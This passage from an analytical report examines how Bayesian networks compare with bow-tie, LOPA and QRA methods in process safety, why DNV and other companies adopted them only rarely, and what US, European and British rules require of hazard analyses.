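Khakzad Rostami also gives an example of a dependence that a bow-tie cannot represent. Escaping petrol can generate static electricity, which makes ignition more likely, so the ignition barrier depends on the top event, the release. A network shows this with an arrow from the release to ignition. A bow-tie can still give the same probability of a fire if the analyst enters the higher ignition probability, because its right-hand side starts only after the release.

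Unnikrishnan's comparison with QRA had a similar result. He carried out a conventional QRA of a petrol tank like the one that leaked in Jaipur, then represented the same hazards in a network. With the same generic failure frequencies, both gave the same risk of death and the same risk contours around the tank. Both also used the same heat and blast calculations, because the network replaced only the part of the QRA that estimates how often events happen. Ahmed (2017), a safety assessor at the Sellafield nuclear site in England, also describes this more limited role in *Quantified Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, calling networks an "emerging technique" for estimating the likelihood of an event in support of a QRA.

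The Italian energy company Eni funded the comparison closest to industry and employed five of its eight authors. *Accounting for Safety Barriers Degradation in the Risk Assessment* (DiMaio, Scapinello and colleagues, 2021) compares a Bayesian network with BART, Eni's own tool, which combines a bow-tie with a simplified QRA. The study covers a slug catcher, a large vessel that receives the mixed flow of oil and gas from offshore platforms and begins separating the liquid from the gas. The hazard was a leak that could lead to a flash fire, jet fire, pool fire or explosion. Both methods rated all four risks as "low".

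Their network describes six safeguards against a leak in more detail than an ordinary bow-tie. Each safeguard can be in a good, medium or poor state, and each state has its own failure probability. For the system that controls the pressure, DiMaio and colleagues worked out the chance of each state from 1,770 pressure readings over a year. The pressure relief system has two valves. It fails with probability 0.04 if both are healthy, 0.15 if only one is and 1 if neither is. The probabilities of these states are 0.25, 0.41 and 0.34, so the system's overall probability of failure is 0.41.

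But the network has no arrows between the safeguards. The formula in the paper's appendix treats them as independent, so the result is the same as multiplying six average failure probabilities by the frequency of a leak without safeguards. That is LOPA's arithmetic with better-informed inputs, and an engineer could do it in a spreadsheet. (The inputs as printed give fire probabilities about ten times smaller than the published ones, so there is probably a misprint somewhere.)

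The missing arrows matter most for one of the six safeguards, the plant's process safety management system. It has a 0.89 probability of being in the poor state, which DiMaio and colleagues count as failure. In a real plant, bad management would also make the other five safeguards less reliable, just as poor maintenance affects both of the reactor's devices. In this network, it only removes one safeguard from the product. The comparison therefore cannot show whether including dependence would have changed Eni's "low" rating. DiMaio and colleagues leave dependencies between pieces of equipment to later work on whole plants.

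Some of the inputs were also very uncertain. For the four safeguards without failure data, DiMaio and colleagues asked eleven experts how often the vessel would leak with no safeguards, and the answers ranged from 0.14 to 100,000 times a year. The experts then estimated the frequency with a safeguard in place, and the ratio of the two answers gave its failure probability. For "operating integrity" in its good state, the implied probabilities ranged from one in a billion to 0.86. The network used the weighted average, 0.31.

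### What happens when new evidence arrives

Supporters of Bayesian networks would say that comparing the methods on identical inputs leaves out a network's main advantage, which is that it can be updated with what happens at the plant. Unnikrishnan, who has worked on QRAs himself, says that most of those done during design end up on a shelf and that hardly anyone updates them once the plant is running. In all three comparisons, changing the evidence changed the results a lot.

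For the Illinois tank, Khakzad Rostami first assumed that a fire with moderate damage and few deaths had occurred and asked for the most likely combination of causes. The network gave a failed pneumatic control unit, a failed thermometer and a broken fan belt. The official investigation had also blamed the temperature control and the fan belt. But each of the three had the highest failure probability among the alternatives in its part of the tree, so anyone could have picked them out from the table of inputs. The fan belt, for example, had a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the fan and 0.001 for a blocked duct.

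Khakzad Rostami then invented a four-year record of incidents at the tank and entered it year by year. The probability of the worst outcome rose by four orders of magnitude, even though that outcome never appears in the record. He concludes that, without better safety measures, it "can be expected in the near future". That conclusion is too strong, because the probability rose from one in 57 million to only about one in 6,000.

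The warning would also be hard to miss without a network. The probability of a vapour escape calculated from the original inputs was about 0.0017, but the invented record has five escapes in the first two years. A plant manager would surely have investigated after the second. The network adds an estimate of how much more likely the rarer and worse outcomes have become, which could help in deciding how much to spend on the repair.

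DiMaio and colleagues updated the slug catcher model with a second set of indicators, meant to represent another year of operation. Two safeguards had improved and four had deteriorated. The yearly probability of a flash fire rose from 0.9 to 4 in a million, of a pool fire from 0.8 to 3, and of a jet fire from 0.2 to 0.7. The paper also gives 4 in a million for an explosion, but this is probably a mistake for 0.4, because the model makes flash fires nine times as likely as explosions. DiMaio and colleagues describe the increase as key information for follow-up decisions. They do not say whether any of the four risks left the "low" category, or what Eni would have done differently.

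Unnikrishnan tested his network for a storage tank on the Jaipur accident, in which petrol leaked for more than an hour before the vapour exploded. The network includes nine main causes and 65 more detailed ones, such as the quality of design, maintenance and procedures. The calculated probability of a leak from the liquid side of the tank was 0.0000018 for a well-run site, 0.0032 for a badly run one and 0.0029 for the conditions at Jaipur before the accident.

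This shows a weakness of conventional QRA. Unnikrishnan says the most important assumption in his own QRA was that the company would design, build and run everything to the required standard. That assumption was badly wrong at Jaipur, and his network allows an analyst to drop it. But he took the Jaipur inputs from the official accident report. The investigators had already concluded that maintenance and procedures there were poor, and the network turned this judgement into a high probability. To show that a network could have given a warning, somebody would need to collect the inputs before an accident, preferably at many sites, and then see which sites later had leaks.

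The network's figures for normal conditions also raise doubts. Even at the well-run site, it gives a 98.9% probability that the quality of human and organisational factors is "poor", compared with 99.8% at Jaipur, so this part of the model hardly distinguishes the two sites. The normal probability of a vapour cloud explosion is about one in 100 billion. If that is a yearly figure for one tank, a hundred thousand such tanks would have one explosion in about a million years, yet the explosions at Buncefield and Jaipur were only four years apart. Like LOPA, a network can multiply small probabilities into a result that is too low if the analyst leaves out the things that make safeguards fail together.

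### Numbers and thresholds

Unnikrishnan also gives the clearest example of dependence changing a number but not a decision. The aim was to determine how reliable the emergency shutdown valve had to be on an oil and gas separator, a pressure vessel with several safeguards. Without that valve, the probability of an accident was 0.00121, and the target was 0.000001. To meet the target, the valve could fail no more than about eight times in 10,000 demands, which puts it in safety integrity level 3 (failure probabilities from 0.0001 up to 0.001).

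He then added poor maintenance planning as a common cause affecting both the control valves and the testing of the relief valve. This raised the accident probability by about 40%, to 0.0017. The shutdown valve could now fail no more than about six times in 10,000 demands, which is still level 3, and Unnikrishnan notes that the requirement "did not change". Each integrity level covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities, so the company would have needed a higher-level valve only if the accident probability had risen above 0.01, about eight times its original value.

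The reactor behaves in the same way. If poor maintenance had the same proportional effect on the better trip, then with the strong link that trip would need an average failure probability of about 0.031 to meet the target. The LOPA already pointed to a level 1 trip, so the company would have bought one anyway. The network would change the trip's specification but not its level, so the company would still have to check that the trip was good enough within that level.

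In another case, Unnikrishnan's network seems to give a result that would matter for a decision, since an operator might move a building because of it. His QRA put the frequency of a fire across the whole surface of the petrol tank at 0.00012 a year, and the network put it at 0.00023. He concludes that the risk to people 75 metres away is nearly twice as high as the QRA had predicted.

However, the two figures measure different things. The network's 0.00023 is the probability that a fire affects a neighbouring tank once a long leak has already happened and both the gas detectors and the control-room operator have failed. To get a yearly frequency, he would have to multiply it by how often those events occur together. Even if he treated the Jaipur leak probability of 0.0029 as a yearly figure and assumed the other safeguards were certain to fail, the result would be less than one in a million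 a year. That would add less than 1% to the QRA's estimate, and the building could stay where it was.

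## What happened when companies tried Bayesian networks

Academics did most of the published comparisons. Unlike DNV's consultants, they did not have to sell the result to a client or keep a model running afterwards. In 2013 DNV asked its consultants what they had done with Bayesian networks and why so few of their colleagues used them.

### DNV's internal review

A few years earlier, DNV's research unit had concluded from a project that Bayesian networks were the future of risk analysis. The networks did not come into wide use, and the group that sets the company's technical direction in risk and reliability asked for a review. Næss and Hanea, both DNV consultants, delivered a draft in October 2013.

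The reviewers started with a list of names from the SOUL project, searched the company's intranet and asked around. They found about 20 people who had come across Bayesian networks in their work, at a company with risk specialists in more than 100 countries. Twelve of the 20 filled in a questionnaire, spoke to the reviewers, or did both. Four people then met in Oslo for a workshop on the technique's strengths and weaknesses, and two of the four were Næss and Hanea themselves.

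The sample was small and included only people who already knew the technique. Two of the twelve, Hanea and Andy Bolsover, belonged to the review team. Bolsover managed SOUL, attended the workshop and verified the report. A consultant who had looked at Bayesian networks once and gone back to fault trees would probably not have been on the list. No clients took part, so the review's findings about clients are based on what consultants believed about them.

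The review's general impression is that networks have significant benefits over traditional methods, which is about what one would expect from this group. Its list of obstacles is more informative, because the people who compiled it mostly wanted the technique to succeed. They may still have been too quick to blame unfamiliarity, which is easier for an enthusiast to accept than a lack of value.

Næss and Hanea noticed that Bayesian network activity at DNV had also varied before, rising in the early to mid-2000s, fading towards the end of the decade, and picking up again with SOUL and MARV.

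### The cost of starting again

One obstacle was that the probability tables grow with each added parent node, which Næss and Hanea say can require "huge quantification efforts". Clients and other analysts may then struggle to follow the reasoning behind so many numbers.

DNV's consultants also had a large stock of conventional models and could put together a new QRA fairly quickly by reusing them. With Bayesian networks they would, in some respects, be starting from scratch. The extra cost would shrink as the company built up a stock of networks, but somebody would have to pay for the first ones. If a conventional QRA cost 100 units, the first network 300, and every later network 90 because it reused parts of the first, DNV would break even at the 21st study. A client who orders a single study has little reason to pay the extra cost of the first network.

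The results also need further processing, because a Bayesian network gives probabilities, whereas a QRA reports frequencies and deaths, such as the expected number of deaths a year or, offshore, the number per 100 million hours worked. SOUL, for example, calculates the probability of a blowout while a rig drills one well. If, for illustration, that probability were 0.0001 and the rig drilled eight wells a year, the frequency would be about 0.0008 blowouts a year. If an average blowout killed five people, the expected number of deaths would be 0.004 a year. Bolsover and Falck say in *Real-time risk assessment and decision support using Bayesian networks* that this conversion is usually straightforward, and it seems unlikely to have put anyone off.

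The physical consequences are more of a problem, because a network does not calculate how gas spreads or how hot a fire gets. Another program has to do this for each relevant combination of conditions. If the size of the hole, the pressure, the wind speed and the wind direction each had five states, there would be 625 combinations. For COCATE, a European research project on pipelines that carry captured carbon dioxide, DNV's consultants ran the company's consequence software over a wide range of conditions and failures. They then used a second program to turn the results into what the review calls "huge correlation tables", and imported those into the network. A conventional QRA also needs many such runs, but DNV already had software and experience for that.

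The total cost is unclear because Næss and Hanea give no budgets or staff hours for any of the projects. The only development time they report is the "several weeks" spent on a model for the oil company Elf, which is not prohibitive for an offshore platform. The cost barrier they describe is mostly that a Bayesian network takes longer and costs more than a conventional study that the client would also accept.

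### A few experts are not enough

Several DNV projects had used GeNIe, a capable free program, so the price of software was not an obstacle. But DNV did not recommend any program to its employees, and the very few who had training in Bayesian statistics were scattered across offices with little formal contact.

Consultants with a technical background also seemed to find Bayesian networks harder to grasp than conventional QRA. Engineers tend to think of a probability as a long-run frequency, such as one failed valve in every hundred tests. In the oil-well example, the 0.2 probability that the mud engineer's competence is poor can instead express how strongly an expert believes it, and the analyst revises it when evidence arrives. Someone who thinks of a failure rate as a fact to look up may think such a number is invented.

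Knowledge of Bayesian networks seems to have spread through DNV partly by personal contact. Peter Friis-Hansen, a research director, championed them in several projects. Narasi Sridhar, who ran the programme behind MARV, later dedicated his book *Bayesian Network Modeling of Corrosion* (2024) to Friis-Hansen for introducing him to the technique, and also thanked a long list of DNV colleagues. When a technique depends on a few enthusiasts, an office can stop using it after one of them leaves.

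DNV rarely used Bayesian networks, even though it had specialists, free software and several completed projects. A general shortage of expertise explains this less well than a lack of knowledge among the staff who write proposals. A specialist can build a network once somebody asks for one, but the colleague writing the proposal first has to recognise that the client's problem suits it. Næss and Hanea expected this to be one of DNV's major difficulties, since Bayesian networks are "not straightforward replacements for existing tools". They recommended lunchtime talks, short training courses with old models to play with, and a network of experienced staff who could advise on proposals.

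### What clients wanted to buy

Næss and Hanea warn that a client who sees a QRA as useful only for compliance or for comparing installations may not want to pay for a more complete risk model. Clients are also used to fault trees, event trees and a single figure, and some are more comfortable with a fixed number they can compare with an acceptance criterion.

Some clients may not even want a range of values. An engineer deciding whether to inspect the reactor's relief valve would want to know there is a one in four chance that the accident frequency is nearly three times the target, but a manager who needs a document showing that the plant meets its target might prefer not to have that in writing. If the analyst reports only the average, the client has paid for the rest of the distribution without using it.

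The consultants partly blamed their clients, but they also admitted that DNV itself did not clearly understand where a Bayesian network would offer enough of a commercial advantage over a traditional QRA. That makes it difficult to persuade clients to pay extra for one.

In one case from the review, DNV's business risk unit in Norway used influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with decisions and costs added, in several analyses of project risk between roughly 1995 and 2005. The unit then went back to more traditional project management methods. One reason cited was that neither analysts nor customers were familiar with the diagrams, which could make customers reluctant to understand and accept them.

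This case is useful because it did not involve rules for hazardous plants or the problem of estimating very rare explosions. The unit also had years to get used to the method, yet its use still ended. The evidence is second-hand and takes up one paragraph in the review, but it suggests that unfamiliarity and weak demand can be enough to end the use of a Bayesian method, even without regulatory pressure.

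### A network in place of the risk analysis

In 1999 Elf had to decide how to reduce the risk from explosions on a North Sea production platform. A workshop had produced a very large number of ideas. Elf implemented some immediately and rejected others. DNV built an influence diagram to compare the rest: a better gas detection system, several changes to the ventilation, and several ways of strengthening the blast walls. Together these gave 40 options.

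The diagram had 61 chance nodes, which are the ordinary variables of a Bayesian network. They represented the stages of the accident, which were the leak, the spread of gas, ignition, the explosion, the failure of a blast wall and the crew's escape by lifeboat. Some nodes had as many as 13 states, to cover the range of wind speeds or blast pressures. Wind data came from the platform's location, blast pressures from detailed simulations of gas flow, and the walls' failure probabilities from discussions with Elf's structural engineers.

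DNV's analysts were also unsure, and may have disagreed, about how to model ignition. They put more than one ignition model into the diagram and gave each a probability of being right. A conventional study would normally pick one model and list it as an assumption.

Other nodes assigned costs to the modifications and to deaths, so the software could compare options by their expected cost. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a stronger wall costs £2 million and reduces the expected cost of deaths from £3 million to £0.5 million. The total falls from £3 million to £2.5 million, so the wall is worth building. The actual study used the diagram to identify the most cost-effective combinations for reducing the risk to a tolerable level. Næss and Hanea do not say which one Elf chose.

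The circumstances were favourable because Elf had one type of accident to consider and a specific, expensive decision to make, and the gas and blast simulations were under way at the same time. An Elf employee presented the work with Bolsover at a conference that year. Even so, the model was simplified and left out jet fires, for example. Næss and Hanea describe it as a coarse QRA for a single event, but treat it as proof that a process QRA in a Bayesian network is feasible. About fifteen years later, Bolsover and Falck still cited it as one of two examples of the "limited application" of Bayesian networks in the oil and gas industry.

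None of the projects in the review replaced the QRA of an entire installation. Næss and Hanea were unsure whether this would be worthwhile, and the table from their workshop includes the warning that replacing large parts of the QRA software with networks "could be prohibitive". To find out, they suggested that DNV invite clients whose QRAs it already held and rebuild some of those QRAs as networks, so that analysts could compare the two versions in detail. A company might not fund this because it would be a large investment and, as Næss and Hanea acknowledged, might show that the existing method is sufficient.

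### A network inside the risk analysis

The review's cheaper proposal was to keep the QRA and improve some of its inputs. Every QRA's register of assumptions includes some probabilities that are very coarse estimates because there are no good historical data. An analyst could replace one of these estimates with a small network, check the network, and later connect several of them. The client would still receive a conventional QRA with the usual figures.

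Two of DNV's competitors in Norway had gone further in this direction. Risk OMT, named for organisational, human and technical factors, estimates how often oil and gas leak on offshore platforms. It was developed mainly by the consultancy Safetec Nordic and the University of Stavanger. The work started from figures by Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, which attributed almost two-thirds of the leaks on Norwegian installations between 2001 and 2005 to manual work. An average leak frequency for valves and flanges does not account for whether the people working on them are well trained or in a hurry.

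Risk OMT keeps the event trees and fault trees of a conventional analysis. A basic event at the bottom of a fault tree might be "worker leaves valve in wrong position", with an average probability of human error. A Bayesian network then adjusts that probability for the specific platform. Its variables are risk influencing factors, which the analyst grades from A (best practice in the industry) through C (average) to F (unacceptable). Factors on the first level, such as competence, influence the error directly, while factors on the second level, such as the management of training, influence those on the first.

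The method also avoids most of the work of filling in tables. If a factor with six grades has three parents with six grades each, its table has 216 rows and needs 1,080 separate probabilities. Risk OMT instead gives each parent a weight for how strongly it influences the factor (5 for high, 3 for medium and 1 for low) and uses standard probability distributions to generate the table. But like noisy-OR, the method leaves no obvious way to represent interactions between factors.

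Risk OMT avoids several of the obstacles described in DNV's review because it comes with ready-made scenarios and networks, has few numbers to fill in, and feeds its result into a QRA that the client already knows how to use. It also had a potential customer in Statoil, the Norwegian state-controlled oil company. In 2013 DNV was discussing with Statoil and with other QRA providers whether to build Risk OMT into their analyses. Næss and Hanea considered it important that competitors and key clients were using or considering Bayesian networks, and listed Risk OMT among the developments that might affect DNV's own offshore work. These discussions did not amount to adoption, but an operator's interest in changing its standard QRA is better evidence of demand than another successful demonstration.

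### Live monitoring of a drilling rig

DNV's developers built SOUL for a different purpose, to recalculate the probability of a blowout as soon as someone entered a new fact. A QRA can take too long for an offshore installation manager, the person in charge on the rig, to use it for today's decisions. It also usually relies on industry averages and does not reflect which equipment is currently broken. In practice, the manager makes a qualitative judgement, which is quick but makes it hard to add up several small problems.

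Bolsover and Falck used an invented example to present SOUL at the Hazards 24 conference in 2014. In it, an experienced mud engineer leaves the rig, and a less experienced one replaces him. The manager then learns that the company did badly in audits of recruitment, contractor management and training. Finally, the upper annular preventer, one of the devices that can seal the well in an emergency, fails a routine test.

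The new engineer raises the probability of a blowout on the next well by only about 2%, because in the network the engineer affects only a few parts of the system, and the equipment for sealing the well is still working at that point. The poor audits raise the probability much more, although a manager might well have worried more about the engineer. The failed preventer causes another large increase, to a level that Bolsover and Falck call intolerable.

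The network uses audit results through backward inference. The arrows run from the crew's competence to the audit results, because a bad audit does not cause a blowout. When the manager enters a poor result, the software lowers its estimates of the competence of more than one person and of the quality of the well design.

This is a good demonstration of what a Bayesian network can do that a bow-tie diagram cannot. But it is unclear whether the figures are right, because the ranking of the three problems follows from probabilities that the developers put into the tables, and Bolsover and Falck report no comparison with the records of actual wells. The failed preventer would also have alarmed the manager without any software. But to stop drilling because of the audits, he would have to trust a model with about 150 variables and defend its result to people who had never seen it.

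Bolsover and Falck list several limitations, including development time, the unfamiliar way of thinking and the difficulty of representing change over time, but say that none is a significant barrier. This seems to contradict the review that Bolsover had helped to produce only months before, mostly because the two documents cover different questions. With training and careful design, a specialist can probably overcome each of the technical limitations, as Bolsover and Falck claim. The review also considered whether DNV would invest in the training and whether clients would pay for the result.

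In 2013 the developers were working on feeding SOUL live data from a remote source. They had also replaced its original screen of buttons and sliders with MARV's interface, which lets users see and change parts of the network. Neither the review nor the conference paper names a rig where a crew used the tool to make its own decisions.

### Models by operators' own staff

Operators may do more with Bayesian networks themselves than a consultancy's trials suggest. In 2017 Ahmed, the Sellafield safety assessor, applied one to a practical problem at the site. A plant there mixes radioactive waste sludge with cement grout in a vessel and tips the mixture into a drum, where it sets. If the mixture is too stiff, it stays in the vessel.

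The inputs to his network are the amount of material in the skip that delivers the sludge, the proportion of water, and the mass of dry grout. With illustrative values for these, the network gives a 78% chance that the mixture will come out. But it also gives a 63% chance that the product is too runny and only a 15% chance that its quality is good, so most of the 78% consists of mixtures that pour easily but are too runny.

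Ahmed checked the model by entering the conditions of earlier trials, and the calculated ratio of water to solids agreed well with the measured one. This is a useful test of the network's equations, but not of the probability that the mixture comes out. He concludes that plant staff could use the network to try out changes without further trials, which are slow and expensive, but he does not report that they had started doing so.

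He is more cautious about accidents. Expert judgement may be acceptable in the tables for a question about mixing sludge, but for a safety case involving a hazard such as a hydrogen explosion, he wants much firmer data, for example from experiments. The technique is therefore easier to introduce where a mistake means a blocked vessel than where it could kill someone. Success with operating problems would still leave the main difficulty in process safety, since few companies can run experiments on rare accidents.

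*Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (Tewari and Paiva, 2022) describes a Bayesian statistical model of workplace injuries developed by two researchers at the oil company ExxonMobil. The model is better described as related to Bayesian networks than as one of them. It combines reports of injuries and near misses with routine observations of how people work, sorted into categories such as protective equipment and barricades, and updates its estimates as new reports come in.

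Each incident has a severity from 0 (no injury) to 5 (several deaths), and the model assigns losses of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to these levels. A category's risk is its expected loss per day. If a category had 0.02 incidents a day at level 1 and 0.0001 at level 4 (a single death), its risk would be 0.02 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.12. Five-sixths of that would come from the rare fatal accidents. The company could send its safety observers to the categories with the highest risk.

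Tewari and Paiva tested the method on simulated data and showed that it could handle real data from large maintenance projects at a petrochemical plant. But they left out risks from processes and equipment, arguing that well-designed safeguards and good practices usually control these. So even at an operator with its own specialists in Bayesian methods, this project concerned falls and missing protective equipment rather than explosions. One likely reason is that workers and inspectors can supply data every day by filing observations, while a plant may run for decades without a major explosion.

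### MARV and the pipeline companies

MARV came closer to routine use than any other trial. It estimates where a pipeline is likely to fail and maps the results. By 2013 its developers had completed their work for Kuwait Oil Company and Zakum Development Company. They considered the Kuwait results "right on target", and measurements from an inspection device inside the pipe supported the predictions for Zakum. According to an article published by Hart Energy, which describes four projects, MARV had been "successfully piloted" in various parts of the world.

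The most detailed public account is *Demonstration of a Multianalytic Risk Management Tool for the California Pipeline Industry* (Ayello, Sridhar and colleagues, 2018). In this project, sponsored by California's energy commission, the team applied MARV to two pipelines with the help of the Southern California Gas Company. The company chose the two threats, external corrosion and damage from other people's digging, and supplied confidential data. DNV modelled the corrosion. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, modelled the excavation damage, starting from diagrams of the sequence of events in which someone plans to dig, the utility marks the pipe or fails to, and a machine or hand tool strikes it.

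The report's best argument for the technique is that it can show which data to collect. In a hypothetical example, an inspection in 2014 finds a corrosion flaw 0.09 inches deep, and the operator knows nothing else about that stretch of pipe. A conventional assessment would need more data before it could start. MARV assigns equal probabilities to the possible values of each unknown, projects the flaw's growth, and calculates which missing fact would reduce the uncertainty most per dollar spent.

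The four most useful facts turn out to be among the cheapest. They are the type of coating, its age, the voltage of the cathodic protection (an electric current that slows corrosion) and how much of the time the current was on. Each costs an estimated $500 to find out. A search for dents would cost $250,000 and reduce the uncertainty far less. Ayello and colleagues then supply values for the four facts and, in a second round, narrow down the voltage further:

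| What the operator knows | Median depth in 2024 (inches) | 99% range (inches) | When the top of the range reaches the failure depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2014 inspection only | 0.23 | 0.09–0.45 | 2023–2024 |
| Also the coating and cathodic protection | 0.16 | 0.09–0.37 | 2028–2029 |
| Also a narrower range for the voltage | 0.14 | 0.09–0.29 | Not before 2034 |

For about $2,000 plus the cost of the second round, the operator could in principle put off an expensive inspection by several years. The example is somewhat favorable to the method, because the extra facts were all good news. A poor coating would presumably have made the inspection due sooner, which would also be worth knowing. Federal rules limit the time between inspections, so the operator could not rely on the model alone.

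This is a different selling point from those in DNV's review. The client gets a list of records to look up and a reason to stop collecting data, both of which a maintenance department can use immediately, rather than a better estimate of an accident frequency. An inspection can also measure the flaw depth a few years later, so the company can find out whether the model was right. Nobody can check an estimated explosion frequency of once in 100,000 years this way.

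The report is less convincing on the financial benefits. It estimates that MARV would save California's gas operators $12 million a year if it prevented two incidents a year. The state had averaged five reported incidents a year over 20 years, so the estimate assumes that MARV would prevent 40% of them. The report offers no evidence for this. The cost of $6 million per incident is also a 20-year average, and probably reflects a few very expensive accidents. In the latest three years, about 27 incidents cost a total of $18 million, or less than $0.7 million each. At that rate, preventing two a year would save about $1.3 million.

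The developers presented their models and results to the Southern California Gas Company through the MARV interface and in two meetings at its headquarters. By the end of the project, the company had held "a number of discussions" about obtaining MARV and using it on other pipelines. It could not yet buy a copy, because DNV offered MARV only as a consulting service while developing a commercial product, so the company depended on DNV for any further analysis.

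DNV was more optimistic two years later. *Smarter data-driven pipeline risk assessment keeps the gas flowing* (2020) says Bayesian networks were "practically unused" in the pipeline industry five years earlier but had since become a growing trend. It lists projects for Petronas, Kinder Morgan, the Chinese oil company CNPC and Shell, and three for the California Energy Commission, which funds research and does not run pipelines. If the list is accurate, several large operators thought the method was worth paying for, which is the best evidence in its favour from any of these trials. But this is the vendor's own marketing, and a list of projects does not show whether any client made the tool part of its normal procedures.

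MARV also seems not to have become an ordinary product. On an undated page, DNV invites interested readers to ask for a demonstration of the "test version". The company's main software for pipeline risk is Synergi Pipeline, whose product page, *Synergi Pipeline*, displays the logos of BP, the Norwegian gas transporter Gassco, the American utility DTE and others. The software offers "Probabilistic Risk Assessment" for incomplete data, a measure of how uncertainty affects the result, and an analysis of where further data would help most. DNV claimed much the same benefits for MARV, but the page mentions neither MARV nor Bayesian networks. Its description of the method refers to likely and worst plausible values, company experts and industry data.

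DNV may have carried over parts of MARV's calculations without advertising them, and customers would have little reason to care. Simpler calculations may also have turned out to provide most of the benefit. Either way, DNV now sells pipeline operators a way to handle missing data, and it no longer seems to regard the Bayesian network as a selling point.

Sridhar, who had moved to Ohio State University, wrote in 2024 that papers on Bayesian networks for corrosion had quadrupled, but that the networks' use in modelling corrosion was "more limited" than in fields such as banking and medical diagnosis. Conventional data also remained in demand. In November 2025 DNV updated a report on generic failure rates, *Recommended failure rates for pipelines*, for Equinor (formerly Statoil). Such rates can go into a Bayesian network too, but an ordinary QRA usually starts from them.

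In its 2020 article, DNV expected regulation to be a major reason for further uptake, because American regulators were moving towards requiring pipeline operators to quantify their risks instead of just ranking them. Such a requirement would give MARV an advantage over a simple scoring system but not over Synergi Pipeline, which also produces quantitative results.

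## What regulators and standards ask for

Regulation could also discourage operators from using Bayesian networks if they expect an inspector to reject an analysis that uses one, even though the rules contain little that would justify a rejection. Among the main laws and standards on process safety, only the Dutch rules for land-use planning prescribe a calculation so fully that a network cannot be used.

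| Law or standard | Where it applies | Choice of method |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA process safety management rule | US plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals | Six named methods, or an equivalent one |
| EPA risk management programme | US plants whose accidents could harm the public | The same list |
| Seveso III directive | European Union | Open |
| COMAH regulations | United Kingdom | Open, but the operator must justify its safeguards |
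| IEC 61511 | Safety instrumented systems in the process industry | Open, with LOPA among the examples |
| NORSOK Z-013 | Norwegian offshore installations | Sets the content of the analysis, not the technique |
| IEC 31010 | Risk assessment in any field | Describes many techniques, including Bayesian networks |
| Dutch external safety rules | Land-use decisions near hazardous sites | Prescribed software and calculation rules |

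### The American list of methods

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. Its process safety rule covers, for example, most processes with 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more of a flammable gas in one place. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the rule's text in the government's online code as of August 2026, requires the employer to use one or more of six named methods or "an appropriate equivalent methodology".

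Three of the six methods are a checklist, a "what-if" discussion and a combination of the two. The other three are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature were wrong; failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail; and the fault tree.

LOPA and bow-tie diagrams spread without being on this list, so the absence of Bayesian networks from it can't explain much of why they are little used. Bayesian networks even have an advantage, because an analyst can make one by translating a fault tree, which OSHA does name. If the two gave the same results from the same inputs, the employer would have a good argument that they were equivalent.

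Most of the listed methods help a team find hazards, whereas LOPA evaluates scenarios already identified. A company can do a HAZOP to comply with the rule and then use LOPA to decide whether it needs another trip. It could use a Bayesian network in the same way without asking whether the network counts as an equivalent method.

The rule, however, requires only "a qualitative evaluation" of how a failure of the safeguards could affect employees, so an employer can comply without estimating how often any accident would happen. An employer who wants only to comply has no reason to pay for a LOPA, let alone a Bayesian network.

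The procedural requirements also favour methods that plant staff know. The team must include an employee with experience of the process and someone who knows the chosen method. A team must also update the analysis at least every five years. A consultant could supply the knowledge of Bayesian networks, but the plant would have to pay for it at every update. In its accompanying guidance, OSHA expects small businesses with less complex processes to use simpler methods, partly because these take less time and fewer people.

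OSHA has made one direct statement on a method outside the list. In May 1995, Sandoz Agro, a company in Illinois, asked the agency to approve the Zurich Hazard Analysis. Miles (1995), the director of OSHA's compliance programmes, replied in July that the employer was responsible for assessing an equivalent method. The company would comply if the method achieved the standard's purpose and allowed the company to meet the rest of the standard.

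Under the letter, a company can use an unlisted method without permission, but it can't get a promise in advance that an inspector will agree with its choice. It might find out whether the inspector agrees only after an accident, when OSHA is looking for violations. A company that chooses a HAZOP avoids this risk. The letter is more than 30 years old and isn't about Bayesian networks, but it interprets a phrase that is still in the rule.

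The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a risk management rule to protect the public outside the plant. It lists the same six methods as OSHA's rule and has the same clause allowing equivalent methods (eCFR, June 2026 text). The EPA also accepts a hazard analysis done for OSHA as an initial analysis.

EPA expanded the rule in 2024. Plants must now consider natural hazards and explain any gaps between the codes they were built to and the latest versions. Some refineries and chemical plants must also add a safeguard. These include sites within a mile of another covered refinery or chemical plant, and sites that have had a reportable accident since their last analysis. They can choose a passive measure, such as a stronger vessel, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces the risk by at least as much.

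Dependence between safeguards could decide whether a plant meets that last requirement. Suppose that a stronger vessel would fail one time in 100. A trip (active) and an alarm response (procedural) that each fail one time in ten appear equally reliable, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But suppose that site management is poor with probability 0.1, and that poor management raises the failure probability of each safeguard from 0.05 to 0.55. Both then fail with probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.0325, which makes the combination more than three times as likely to fail as the vessel. The rule doesn't specify how to make the comparison, so an inspector might accept a simple multiplication.

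This requirement may not last. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency added requirements in 2017, most of which never took effect, repealed some of them in 2019, and restored many in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to change the rule again. The changes would revise the provisions on safer technology, natural hazards and third-party audits, among others, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), and the agency extended the comment period to 11 May.

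In August, the law firm Spencer Fane still described the changes as a proposal in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), and said that EPA wants to bring its programme closer to OSHA's rule. The two already share a list of methods, so closer alignment is no reason to expect a different one.

### Safety reports in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 requires operators of the larger hazardous sites to submit a safety report that describes the possible major accidents and "their probability or the conditions under which they occur". Operators can therefore describe the conditions without giving a probability. The directive also requires an assessment of the extent and severity of the possible harm, but it names no method for this assessment or for estimating probability. Because member states can add their own requirements,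 the Netherlands and Britain, which was then a member, developed very different systems.

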